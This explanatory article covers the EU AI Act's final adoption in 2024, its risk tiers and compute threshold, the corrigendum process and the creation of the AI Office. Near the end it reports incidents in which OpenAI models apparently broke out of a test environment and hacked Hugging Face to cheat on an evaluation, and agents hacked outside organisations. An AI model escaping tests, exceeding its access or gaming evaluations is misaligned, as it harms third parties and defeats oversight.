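# The EU AI Act, April to June 2024: final adoption and building the AI Office

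## What was the AI Act, and how far had it got by April 2024?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that sets rules for AI according to the risk it poses. Its official name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and as a regulation it directly binds companies and authorities in all 27 member states. The EU completed its adoption between April and June 2024. In the same three months the European Commission, the EU's executive, organised the AI Office, which supervises the models behind products such as ChatGPT. By 1 April most of the political disputes were over. Negotiators had agreed on the content, the member states' ambassadors had endorsed it, and the European Parliament had voted for it once.

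### Rules that depend on the use

Most of the Act regulates what people do with AI. It attaches many duties to a program that picks a shoplifter out of stored camera footage, but none to a similar program that sorts holiday photographs. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) set out four levels of risk, and all four remain in the final law.

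The top level consists of practices that the Act bans outright. *EU AI Act*, a short public guide from the European Parliament, gives the example of a voice-activated toy that encourages dangerous behaviour in children. The Act also bans social scoring (ranking people by their behaviour or status), the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in a limited number of serious cases.

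The 2024 text had eight such bans, all of which still stand. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, added a ninth, against AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators justified the addition by pointing to the spread of "nudification" apps since 2024.

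High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, are one level down, and companies may sell them if they meet strict conditions. A system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a medical device, or because it is used in a listed sensitive area, such as education, employment, credit, policing, border control or the courts. According to the European Commission's overview of the law, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write detailed documentation, and ensure human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These are the Act's most demanding rules for ordinary businesses, and the EU has since postponed their start date.

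Transparency duties are much lighter. A company that offers a chatbot must design it so that people know from the start of the first conversation that they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* calls for a narrow reading of the exception for cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Businesses that publish deepfakes must label them, and companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

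All other AI systems, such as spam filters and AI in video games, count as minimal risk, and the Act adds no rules for them. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU fall into this category.

### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

Classifying AI systems by use is difficult when a model has no particular use. The same language model can write poems, screen job applicants and explain chemistry, and its developer may not know which of these its customers intend to do. ChatGPT appeared a year and a half after the Commission's proposal, and the final Act contains a separate chapter for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The legal definition (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 51*) covers models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. It excludes models that developers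 use only for research or prototyping before release. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of GPAI models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties of every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Developers who release a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

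Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread at scale. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples: a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons, an autonomous model that people fail to keep under control, or large-scale disinformation. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The open-source exemption does not apply to these models. Parliament's guide names GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when negotiators struck their deal, as one such model.

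Legislators chose to identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary calculations such as multiplying two numbers. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second without pause would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips would take just under twelve days.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its provider used more than 10^25 operations to train it. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and any model that has them counts as a model with systemic risk. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the same edition, specifies that the count covers all computation used to improve the model before release, including the main training run, the generation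 of artificial training data and later fine-tuning.

Providers can contest this presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that the model is less capable than the threshold implies. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the day the model met the threshold, so arguing does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools the model can access.

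The threshold's weak point is that it is fixed at 10^25, while "high-impact" is relative to the best models of the day. As developers use more computation for training, models well short of the frontier exceed the threshold, while better algorithms let others reach high capability without exceeding it. The legislators knew this. They described compute in the preamble as only one of the relevant approximations and 10^25 as an initial threshold, and they gave the Commission the power to change the number by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself without reopening the law.

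The Commission has been slow to use that power. Luca Bertuzzi of the news service MLex reported in July 2025 that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Nine months later he wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold from the 2024 text. A threshold that is too low does less damage than one that is too high, because providers can contest their classification, whereas a model that the threshold misses may go unexamined.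 But dealing with tens of challenges would take up a lot of the Commission's time.

### Who enforces what

The Act handles enforcement separately for AI systems and AI models. An AI system is the product people use, such as a recruitment tool, and a model is the component inside it. National authorities are responsible for most systems. Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, this authority can demand documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Each state also needs a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale.

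The Commission alone is responsible for general-purpose models, and it acts through the AI Office. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*, the AI Office is a function of the Commission, which created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and any reference to the AI Office in the Act means the Commission.

The 2024 wording of Article 75, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya has kept online (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75*), gave the AI Office powers to supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and the model it was built on. A company's chatbot built on its own model therefore came under the AI Office, while another firm's recruitment tool built on the same model came under a national authority. The amendments of July 2026, now in the European Commission's *Article 75*, made this power exclusive to the AI Office and extended it to providers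 within the same corporate group and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. They excluded areas with their own supervisors, such as critical infrastructure, banking and policing.

The shift towards Brussels has a practical background. Marcelin cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because national authorities still do most of the work, and the early record supports this. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, yet in March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for only eight of the 27. The AI Office, which handles central enforcement, has moved faster. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect.

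### From proposal to first vote

The Commission drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind, and under the ordinary legislative procedure the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union must then adopt the same text. EU citizens elect Parliament's members directly, while ministers from the national governments vote in the Council. (The European Council, where heads of state or government meet, is a different body.) Parliament votes first. If the Council approves Parliament's version, the law has passed, and if it does not, the text goes to a second reading. To avoid a second reading, negotiators for the two sides usually strike a deal before Parliament's formal vote.

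The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, according to the European Sources Online chronology. Their negotiators reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of what the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* calls "marathon" talks.

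For some weeks it was uncertain whether the deal would hold. France, Germany and Italy had wanted softer rules for the most capable models, according to The Decoder's *EU ambassadors wave EU AI Act*. The deal went first to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions. Coreper approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024, the German economy ministry announced (BMWK, 2024). The text changed little at the last minute, a source told Agence Europe. A declaration alongside it helped persuade the doubters, according to the agency's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*, and the French economy ministry said it now supported the law "because we have been heard".

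The Council's representative wrote to Parliament the same day and undertook to approve Parliament's position. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the resolution adopting the agreed text at first reading on 13 March 2024, records the letter. Parliament voted 523 to 46 in favour, with 49 abstentions, or about 85% support among those who took part. Brando Benifei, the Italian member who had co-led the work in Parliament, spoke of "a historic day". Euronews' *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2024) gave May as the expected month of entry into force, but the law entered into force on 1 August.

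*The EU AI Act Newsletter*, written by Uuk and published fortnightly by the Future of Life Institute, covered the months that followed. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology and also runs artificialintelligenceact.eu. It engages in EU policy itself, and it welcomed Parliament's vote as the result of "years of dedication and hard work" (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

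The Council still had to vote, but its ambassadors' endorsement and the letter of 2 February left little doubt that it would approve the Act. It had to adopt the same text as Parliament, and that text was not yet final. EU lawyer-linguists, who check that a law is correct and consistent in every official language, were still working on it, and their corrections came out in April (Hogan Lovells, *Digital Transformation Notes*, 2024).

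## How did the approved text become law?

The European Parliament had to vote on the AI Act again in April 2024. According to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024), members had voted in March on a version that EU legal experts had not translated or validated. Before the March vote, the lawyer-linguists had had only three months since the December agreement to make the text consistent across the 24 official languages in which it applies. Waiting for them to finish would have been risky because elections were due on 6 to 9 June and the plenary week of 22 to 25 April was the outgoing Parliament's last.

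The Council could not correct the mistakes itself without triggering a second reading, because Article 294(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets it adopt an act at first reading only in Parliament's wording. A newly elected Parliament would have had to handle that second reading. The corrections therefore had to become part of Parliament's position before the Council voted.

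Many other laws went through the corrigendum procedure that spring. The Council of the EU's *Proposals under the ordinary legislative procedure expected to undergo the Corrigendum Procedure* (2024), a notice from late June, lists 25 further files still awaiting it.

### Approval without a vote

Rule 241 of the European Parliament's Rules of Procedure sets out how to correct a faulty text (European Parliament, 2023). The President refers a draft corrigendum to the committee responsible. If Parliament agreed the text with other institutions, the President must first get their consent to the corrections. Parliament published the AI Act's corrigendum on 16 April, according to *EU* (2024), a notice from the legal information service DataGuidance.

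The committee must confirm that there is an error and that the proposed wording is a proper way to correct it. The internal market and consumer protection committee and the civil liberties committee shared responsibility for the AI Act. Both examined the corrigendum on 18 April, the law firm Steptoe reported.

Parliament then announces the corrigendum at its next plenary session. A political group, or a twentieth of all members, has 24 hours to demand a vote. If nobody does, the corrigendum counts as approved. If Parliament votes to reject the corrigendum, it goes back to the committee, which can amend it or drop the matter.

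The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2024) for Monday 22 April list an item on corrigenda under Rule 241, so the deadline for objecting to any corrigendum announced that day was Tuesday 23 April. Nobody asked for a vote on the AI Act, according to *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco. Agence Europe dated the approval to Wednesday 24 April.

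So there is no April tally to compare with the 523 votes in favour in March. The Act is also missing from the 73 legislative acts listed in the Council of the EU's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the European Parliament* (2024), which covers that week. Legally, Parliament had corrected its position of 13 March, not adopted anything new.

Tacit approval is a weak safeguard in such a busy week, when few members can have compared the two versions line by line. It is acceptable only if the changes do no more than correct errors.

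### Did the corrections change the meaning?

Most did not. DataGuidance describes changes to language, numbering and cross-references. But one sentence came out of the process with its meaning reversed.

The corrected version changed Article 2(12), on open-source software. The law firm Hogan Lovells called the change material and "a real surprise". By the firm's summary, the Act in its earlier version "applies to" AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they met certain conditions. Under the corrected version, the Act "does not apply" to such systems unless a company markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or they fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50.

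The correction changed the literal meaning of the sentence but almost certainly restored what the negotiators had meant, which is what Rule 241 is for. The old sentence made little sense because, with the same exceptions attached, it would have regulated a hobbyist's harmless open-source program and exempted an open-source tool for screening job applicants.

Hogan Lovells also suspected that the new sentence had made the separate exemptions for open-source general-purpose models redundant. That seems wrong, because Article 2(12) covers AI systems, not models, so developers of open models still need their own exemption. The firm had better reason to doubt whether the open-source exemption covers the many businesses that make their money from paid services around free software. Recital 103 seems to withhold it from components that developers charge for or otherwise monetise. The corrigendum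 left the question to later guidelines.

Most of the editing between the political agreement and the final text mattered little. The rule on live facial recognition by police moved from Article 5(1)(d) to Article 5(1)(h), and two rules on testing schemes moved from Articles 53(4) and 54(1) to Articles 57(12) and 59(1). No duty changed. Austria was still using the old numbers in mid-May.

The text went through one more round of minor edits before the Council vote. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch (2024) compared the versions and found only corrected footnotes, lower-case letters in chapter headings and a few fixed typos.

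### The Council adopts the Act

On 14 May the Council's secretariat sent a short note to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors. Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) argued that Parliament's vote reflected the compromise between the institutions and should therefore be acceptable. It asked Coreper to confirm this and to put the Act on a ministerial agenda as an "A" item, which ministers approve without debate. Coreper did so on 15 May.

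EU ministers for transport, telecommunications and energy met in Brussels on 21 May. The Council of the EU's *Complément nº 1 à la liste provisoire des points "A"* (2024), a late addition to their agenda, listed the Act alongside a request to approve the declarations for that week's AI summit in Seoul.

The Council could adopt the Act by qualified majority rather than unanimously, because the Act's legal bases are Articles 16 and 114 TFEU, on data protection and the internal market. A qualified majority is at least 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Opponents can block a law only if they number at least four states. This rule had mattered over the winter, when France, Germany and Italy were hesitating. The three have almost half of the EU's population, far more than the 35% needed to block, but they would still have needed a fourth country.

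The Council adopted the AI Act unanimously, according to *Council approves the AI Act* by the think tank Open Future. The official voting sheet, the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2024), is dated 22 May. Coreper had also been unanimous in February.

### What France and Austria put on record

France and Austria each made a statement for the minutes, and the Council of the EU circulated both as an addendum to the secretariat's note. A government can attach such a statement even if it votes for the law. These statements have no legal force, but they show where a government expects problems.

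France welcomed the Act and set out how it wanted the EU to implement it. It called for a framework "conducive to the development of innovation in Europe" and held the Commission to its declaration of 2 February, which had helped win over doubters. The Commission had promised expert groups and consultations on how the Act fits with rules for particular industries, so that companies would not have to duplicate work. It had also promised a template for the summary of training data that model providers must publish, one that would protect business secrets while still being useful to copyright holders. France also wanted the rules updated as technology changed, "in particular for the classification parameters" for general-purpose models. The best-known of those parameters is the 10^25 threshold.

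Austria's statement is much more critical. Austria had taken this position by February, since its statement for that month's meeting, *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024), opens in the same words. The May version lists eight objections. Its English text uses the old draft numbering. The final article numbers given here are from a revision two days later, which survives in Portuguese as the Council of the EU's *Projeto de Regulamento do Parlamento Europeu e do Conselho* (2024).

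Half of the objections concern policing and biometrics. Austria doubted that a market regulation was the right place to limit law enforcement, because the need for AI and its risks are very different for businesses and police forces. It thought the exceptions in Article 5(1)(h), which let police use live remote biometric identification in public places, went too far, despite the safeguards negotiators had added. It also wanted to ban "post" identification, in which police search recorded footage, but the Act classifies this as high-risk instead.

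Austria also wanted emotion recognition and biometric categorisation banned, but the Act bans each only in part. Its ban on categorisation covers systems that use biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

Three more objections concern regulatory sandboxes, controlled schemes in which companies develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Article 57(12) shields participants from fines. Austria argued that this contradicts the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has no such exemption and guarantees data protection authorities full independence in deciding on fines. Article 59(1) lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose. Austria called this a "blanket, indiscriminate" permission that people could not foresee when they handed over their data. Austria also complained that the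 article does not distinguish ordinary personal data from sensitive categories such as health data, and that it leaves out the GDPR's principle of collecting and using no more data than necessary.

Article 59 allows reuse only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in listed areas such as health, energy and transport, and only where anonymous or synthetic data would not do, so calling it a blanket permission goes too far. Participants are also protected from fines only if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Austria's point about sensitive data was stronger, because the article does not treat such data separately.

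Austria's last objection concerned consumer policy. The Commission can add uses to the list of high-risk systems in Annex III, but only within the eight areas already there. Austria pointed out that the Commission therefore could not add connected products or virtual assistants if they turned out to be dangerous.

France has since had more success than Austria. The 2026 amendments added a ban, but not one that Austria had asked for. They also eased the requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That is close to the spirit of the French statement, although the compute threshold did not change.

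### Publication and the calendar

After 21 May, the only remaining steps were for the presidents of the European Parliament and the Council to sign the Act and for the EU to publish it. The Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to the first worldwide rules on AI* (2024), the press release of that day, said the Act would be published "in the coming days". The presidents signed it on 13 June, which is why its official title carries that date, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, 52 days after the press release. Under Article 113 of the adopted text, the Act entered into force on the twentieth day after publication, 1 August 2024.

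The Act became law when it entered into force, but this put almost no immediate duties on companies. The duties start in stages, which the negotiators had set in months from entry into force: 6 for the bans, 12 for general-purpose models, 24 for most other rules and 36 for high-risk systems under product safety law. Each period runs to the end of its last day, so the duties start on the 2nd of a month rather than the 1st.

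Every stage depended on the publication date, and that spring's forecasts were all too early. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) put publication in May and the bans in December. Agence Europe thought the Act would probably enter into force at the end of May. In the week of the Council vote, Kroet wrote in Euronews (*Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*) that the law would take effect in June, the bans in November and the rules for general-purpose models in May 2025. Those last two dates would require the Act to have entered into force in May. Kroet also gave three years for high-risk systems in general, whereas the law allowed only two for those in the listed sensitive areas.

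| Rules | Expected in spring 2024 | Date in the 2024 law | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | End of May or June 2024 | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
| Original bans and general provisions | November or December 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, governance, most penalties | May 2025 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties, fines for model providers | Mid-2026 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time for some older systems |
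| High-risk systems in listed sensitive areas | Mid-2027 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under product safety law | Mid-2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI-generated abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Not foreseen | None | 2 December 2026 |

The 2024 text made exceptions to the main dates for products already in use. Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 had until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026 came under the Act only if their design changed significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. AI in the EU's own large databases, such as the Eurodac system for comparing biometric data, had to comply by the end of 2030.

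### The postponement of 2026

Slow publication delayed the Act by two or three months, and the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed part of it by much longer. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, White & Case reported. They entered into force on 27 July, postponing the rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive areas six days before those rules were due to apply.

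Those rules moved back by 16 months to 2 December 2027, so people whose job or loan applications go through such systems will wait until then for the protections the rules provide. The rules for high-risk products moved back by a year. Companies that had gambled on a delay were right that they did not need to prepare for the original deadline.

Most of the other application dates stayed the same. The European Parliament and Council of the EU kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the transparency duties, but gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets the same December date for the new ban. Articles 102 to 110, which adapt other EU laws to the AI Act, applied from 27 July 2026, six days earlier than originally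 scheduled.

### Errors that survived

The lawyer-linguists missed some errors in April 2024. Since publication, the Council's legal service has circulated at least four further sets of corrections, covering eleven languages but not English. These follow a different procedure from the 2024 corrigendum because they correct a published law rather than Parliament's position. The legal service sends a draft to Parliament and to the member states, which have between three and eight days to comment.

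The largest set of corrections is the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025), a draft of 17 September for nine languages. The standards publisher DIN Media lists a corrigendum dated 9 October in its *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

Some of the September corrections are trivial. The French version used a plural instead of a singular, and the Spanish version got a new word for "deepfake". Others are significant. The definition of a biometric categorisation system excludes software that sorts people only as a minor, technically necessary part of another commercial service. The German version was missing the word "not", so it covered exactly the systems it should have excluded. The Swedish definition of a provider omitted companies that have someone else develop a system for them. In the Irish, Slovak and Swedish versions, a correction concerned how the compute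 threshold of 10^25 operations was printed. Without a raised exponent, it reads as 1,025 operations, which any computer can perform almost instantly.

Another "not" was missing from the Dutch version of Recital 19, which explains which places count as publicly accessible for the rules on live facial recognition, so it included online spaces because they are not physical ones. The Council of the EU circulated the correction in December 2025. In March, Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026) corrected the Czech version of Article 19, which had required users of high-risk systems, rather than providers, to keep the automatic logs. In April, the Council of the EU corrected numbering errors, including a Dutch article with two paragraphs numbered 11.

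A court would probably not have enforced any of these errors, because all language versions of an EU law are equally authentic and judges compare them when one differs from the others. But a small German software company relying on the German text would have had the wrong definition for more than a year.

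## What was the AI Office, and what was it set up to do?

The AI Office is older than the Act it helps to enforce. The Commission set it up in stages, so accounts date its start anywhere from January to June 2024.

The European Commission adopted its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) nine days before the member states' ambassadors endorsed the Act, and the decision took effect on 21 February. According to its preamble, the Commission wanted to start preparing before Parliament and the Council had adopted the law. On 29 May the Commission announced the Office's internal structure, with Lucilla Sioli as head, and the new units took effect on 16 June. Kroet noted in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that the announcement came sooner than expected, since Sioli had said the formal approval would take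 longer.

These steps gave the Office no power over any company. It gained that power only when the Act's enforcement rules began to apply in August 2026, after the Act had entered into force.

### A department, not an agency

The January decision makes the Office part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, rather than a separate body. The Office is subject to that department's annual management plan. According to a footnote, it is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules. That category covers bodies such as the Publications Office, which have their own budget lines.

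The decision provided no new money either. The Office's officials were to be DG CONNECT staff who already worked on AI or could be moved from other jobs. The Commission would pay for the Office's other staff by redirecting administrative funds from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and would cover operating costs from the programme's AI budget. The Office therefore had to compete with DG CONNECT's other work for staff and with the programme's AI projects for money.

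The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so the French or German government cannot legally tell the Office to leave a company alone. But the Office has no such independence from the Commission's own leadership. Under the January decision, it investigates possible infringements and helps prepare decisions, which the Commission then takes. Commissioners must also consider trade disputes and industrial policy, which could influence whether they fine an AI company.

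The Commission set up the AI Office as one of its own departments. This was one of three designs that Novelli, Hacker and colleagues compared in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (2024). The others were a separate agency and a hybrid in which a department works with one or more agencies. A department gives the Commission the most control and an agency the least. Novelli and colleagues preferred the hybrid as a balance between the two.

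Speed was a good reason for that choice. A new agency would have needed its own founding law, and the Act's first bans were due to apply six months after entry into force. Novelli and colleagues themselves call the time it takes to found an agency a significant drawback at national level, and the process would have been at least as slow at EU level. The need for speed justifies starting with a department, but it does not explain why the Office should remain one.

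### Five units and two advisers

The European Commission's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, the press release of 29 May, introduced five units.

| Unit | Tasks announced in May 2024 | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and compliance | Work with member states to apply the Act uniformly; contribute to investigations; administer sanctions | Enforcement |
| AI safety | Identify systemic risks of very capable models, ways to reduce them, and methods for testing models | Enforcement |
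| Excellence in AI and robotics | Fund research and development; coordinate GenAI4EU, a programme to bring generative AI into European industry and public services | Promotion |
| AI for societal good | Run international projects on uses such as weather modelling, cancer diagnosis and reconstruction | Promotion |
| AI innovation and policy coordination | Oversee the EU's AI strategy; track trends and investment; encourage businesses to adopt AI; support regulatory sandboxes | Mostly promotion |

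The Commission also planned two advisory posts. The lead scientific adviser was to ensure that the Office evaluated models to a high scientific standard. The adviser for international affairs was to follow up the Commission's commitments to work with other countries on trustworthy AI.

Two of the five units enforce the law, and the other three mainly promote the technology. The founding decision also gives the Office both roles: investigating infringements and supporting AI that contributes to "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union".

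The Commission's main argument for combining the two was expertise. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024), Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, said the Office would give the Commission the knowledge to implement the Act and would also foster a European AI industry. His colleague Margrethe Vestager stressed coherent implementation and said the Office would test models "together with developers and a scientific community". Stieffatre's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* cites a senior EU official who gave a more practical reason. The EU's Court of Auditors had published a critical assessment of EU AI policy that same day, and the official argued that the new structure would improve both the analysis of EU funding and political coordination, as the auditors recommended.

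This argument has some merit. People who fund AI research hear early about new techniques, and a regulator that needs to test frontier models can use that knowledge. Few engineers can run such tests, so it also makes sense to keep them in one body.

The argument against giving one office both jobs is that they can conflict. One unit may have to recommend withdrawing a model whose development another unit has funded, and both units report to the same director. The Commission avoids this in competition policy by having one department pursue cartels and another handle industrial policy.

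Most developers of the largest models are American, while the EU's support goes mainly to European companies. The likelier danger is therefore that the Office treats a company like Mistral more gently than OpenAI, or appears to, rather than that it goes easy on everyone. An American company facing a fine could point out that its regulator also promotes its competitors. The Commission could easily have reduced this problem by putting the promotion units in another directorate of DG CONNECT.

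### CAIDP Europe's criticism

In *EU AI Office* (2024), CAIDP Europe, a civil society organisation that works on AI and fundamental rights, welcomed the Office's timely creation. But it called the Office a "slight adaptation" of DG CONNECT's directorate for AI and digital industry, and regretted the "opacity" around the process.

The description was fair. Kroet also called the Office a restructuring of an existing unit, and Sioli had headed the directorate. It is less clear whether this was a fault. The Office could start work within weeks because its staff already knew the subject, and a more ambitious design would have taken longer.

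CAIDP Europe made a stronger case about the Office's links with other parts of the Commission. It asked what role the department for justice and consumers, which is responsible for fundamental rights and data protection, would have. It also asked how the Office would coordinate with the teams enforcing the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market power of large technology companies. It complained that the Office's first public webinar, on risk assessment and compliance, had not discussed fundamental rights.

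The January decision addressed only part of this. It required the Office to coordinate fully with enforcement of both digital laws and to work with other departments, but it gave the justice department no specific role and set up no joint body. The tasks the Commission announced for the five units did not mention fundamental rights, although protecting them is one of the Act's stated aims.

Some of the missing links came later. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is now one of five permanent members of the Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts whose role is only to advise the Commission and the AI Board. But the forum has 174 other members, and according to FRA (2026), it was to meet for the first time on 19 June 2026, more than two years after the Office's structure became public.

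### Powers over general-purpose models

The Act gives the Commission four main powers over the providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Office does the work.

Under Article 91, the Office can request the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to check whether they comply.

If that is not enough, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It may bring in independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or source code.

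Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.

Finally, it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the rules on models, gives false information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a corrective measure.

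The Office could use all four powers from 2 August 2026. The duties of model providers had started a year earlier, so for that year companies had to follow rules that the Office could not enforce. It could only talk to them, and Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found its approach "very cooperative". The exception was the power to designate a model as having systemic risk, which started with the duties in August 2025.

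In the second half of July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In late August, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, which covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Dozens of companies received them (Boursorama, 2026, *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

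On 11 September a Commission spokesman told providers to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The 2024 text makes an exception for research and prototype models, so a company could argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Office's powers even if it has broken into someone else's servers. That would be a serious gap, since developers often test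 their most capable models for months before release.

### Preparations in May and June 2024

The Office had no powers yet, so it spent the spring of 2024 preparing. One project was the AI Pact, a scheme to get companies to follow parts of the Act before they had to. It had started by mid-May, according to the newsletter summaries in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*. Under the first of the Pact's two "pillars", participants attend workshops and exchange good practices. Under the second, companies make public pledges with timelines and report on their progress.

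More than a hundred companies had signed the Pact by late September 2024. Each committed, at a minimum, to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, list its systems likely to count as high-risk, and work to improve its staff's understanding of AI. These promises are modest, since any company facing the Act would need to do much the same anyway. Over half went further and also pledged human oversight, risk reduction and labels on some AI-generated content. The Pact has no penalties, so it mostly helped companies that already meant to comply.

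The member states' representatives on the AI Board met on 19 June at a Commission building in Brussels. The Board advises the Commission and national governments on applying the Act consistently and can issue recommendations and opinions, as Akin's *EU Commission Host First High-Level Meeting of the New EU AI Board* (2024) explains. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat.

All 27 countries sent senior delegates. IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduces the agenda, which covered the Board's role, national plans for supervision, the Commission's first priorities, and organisational questions such as how to choose a chair. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, attended as an observer, as did Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

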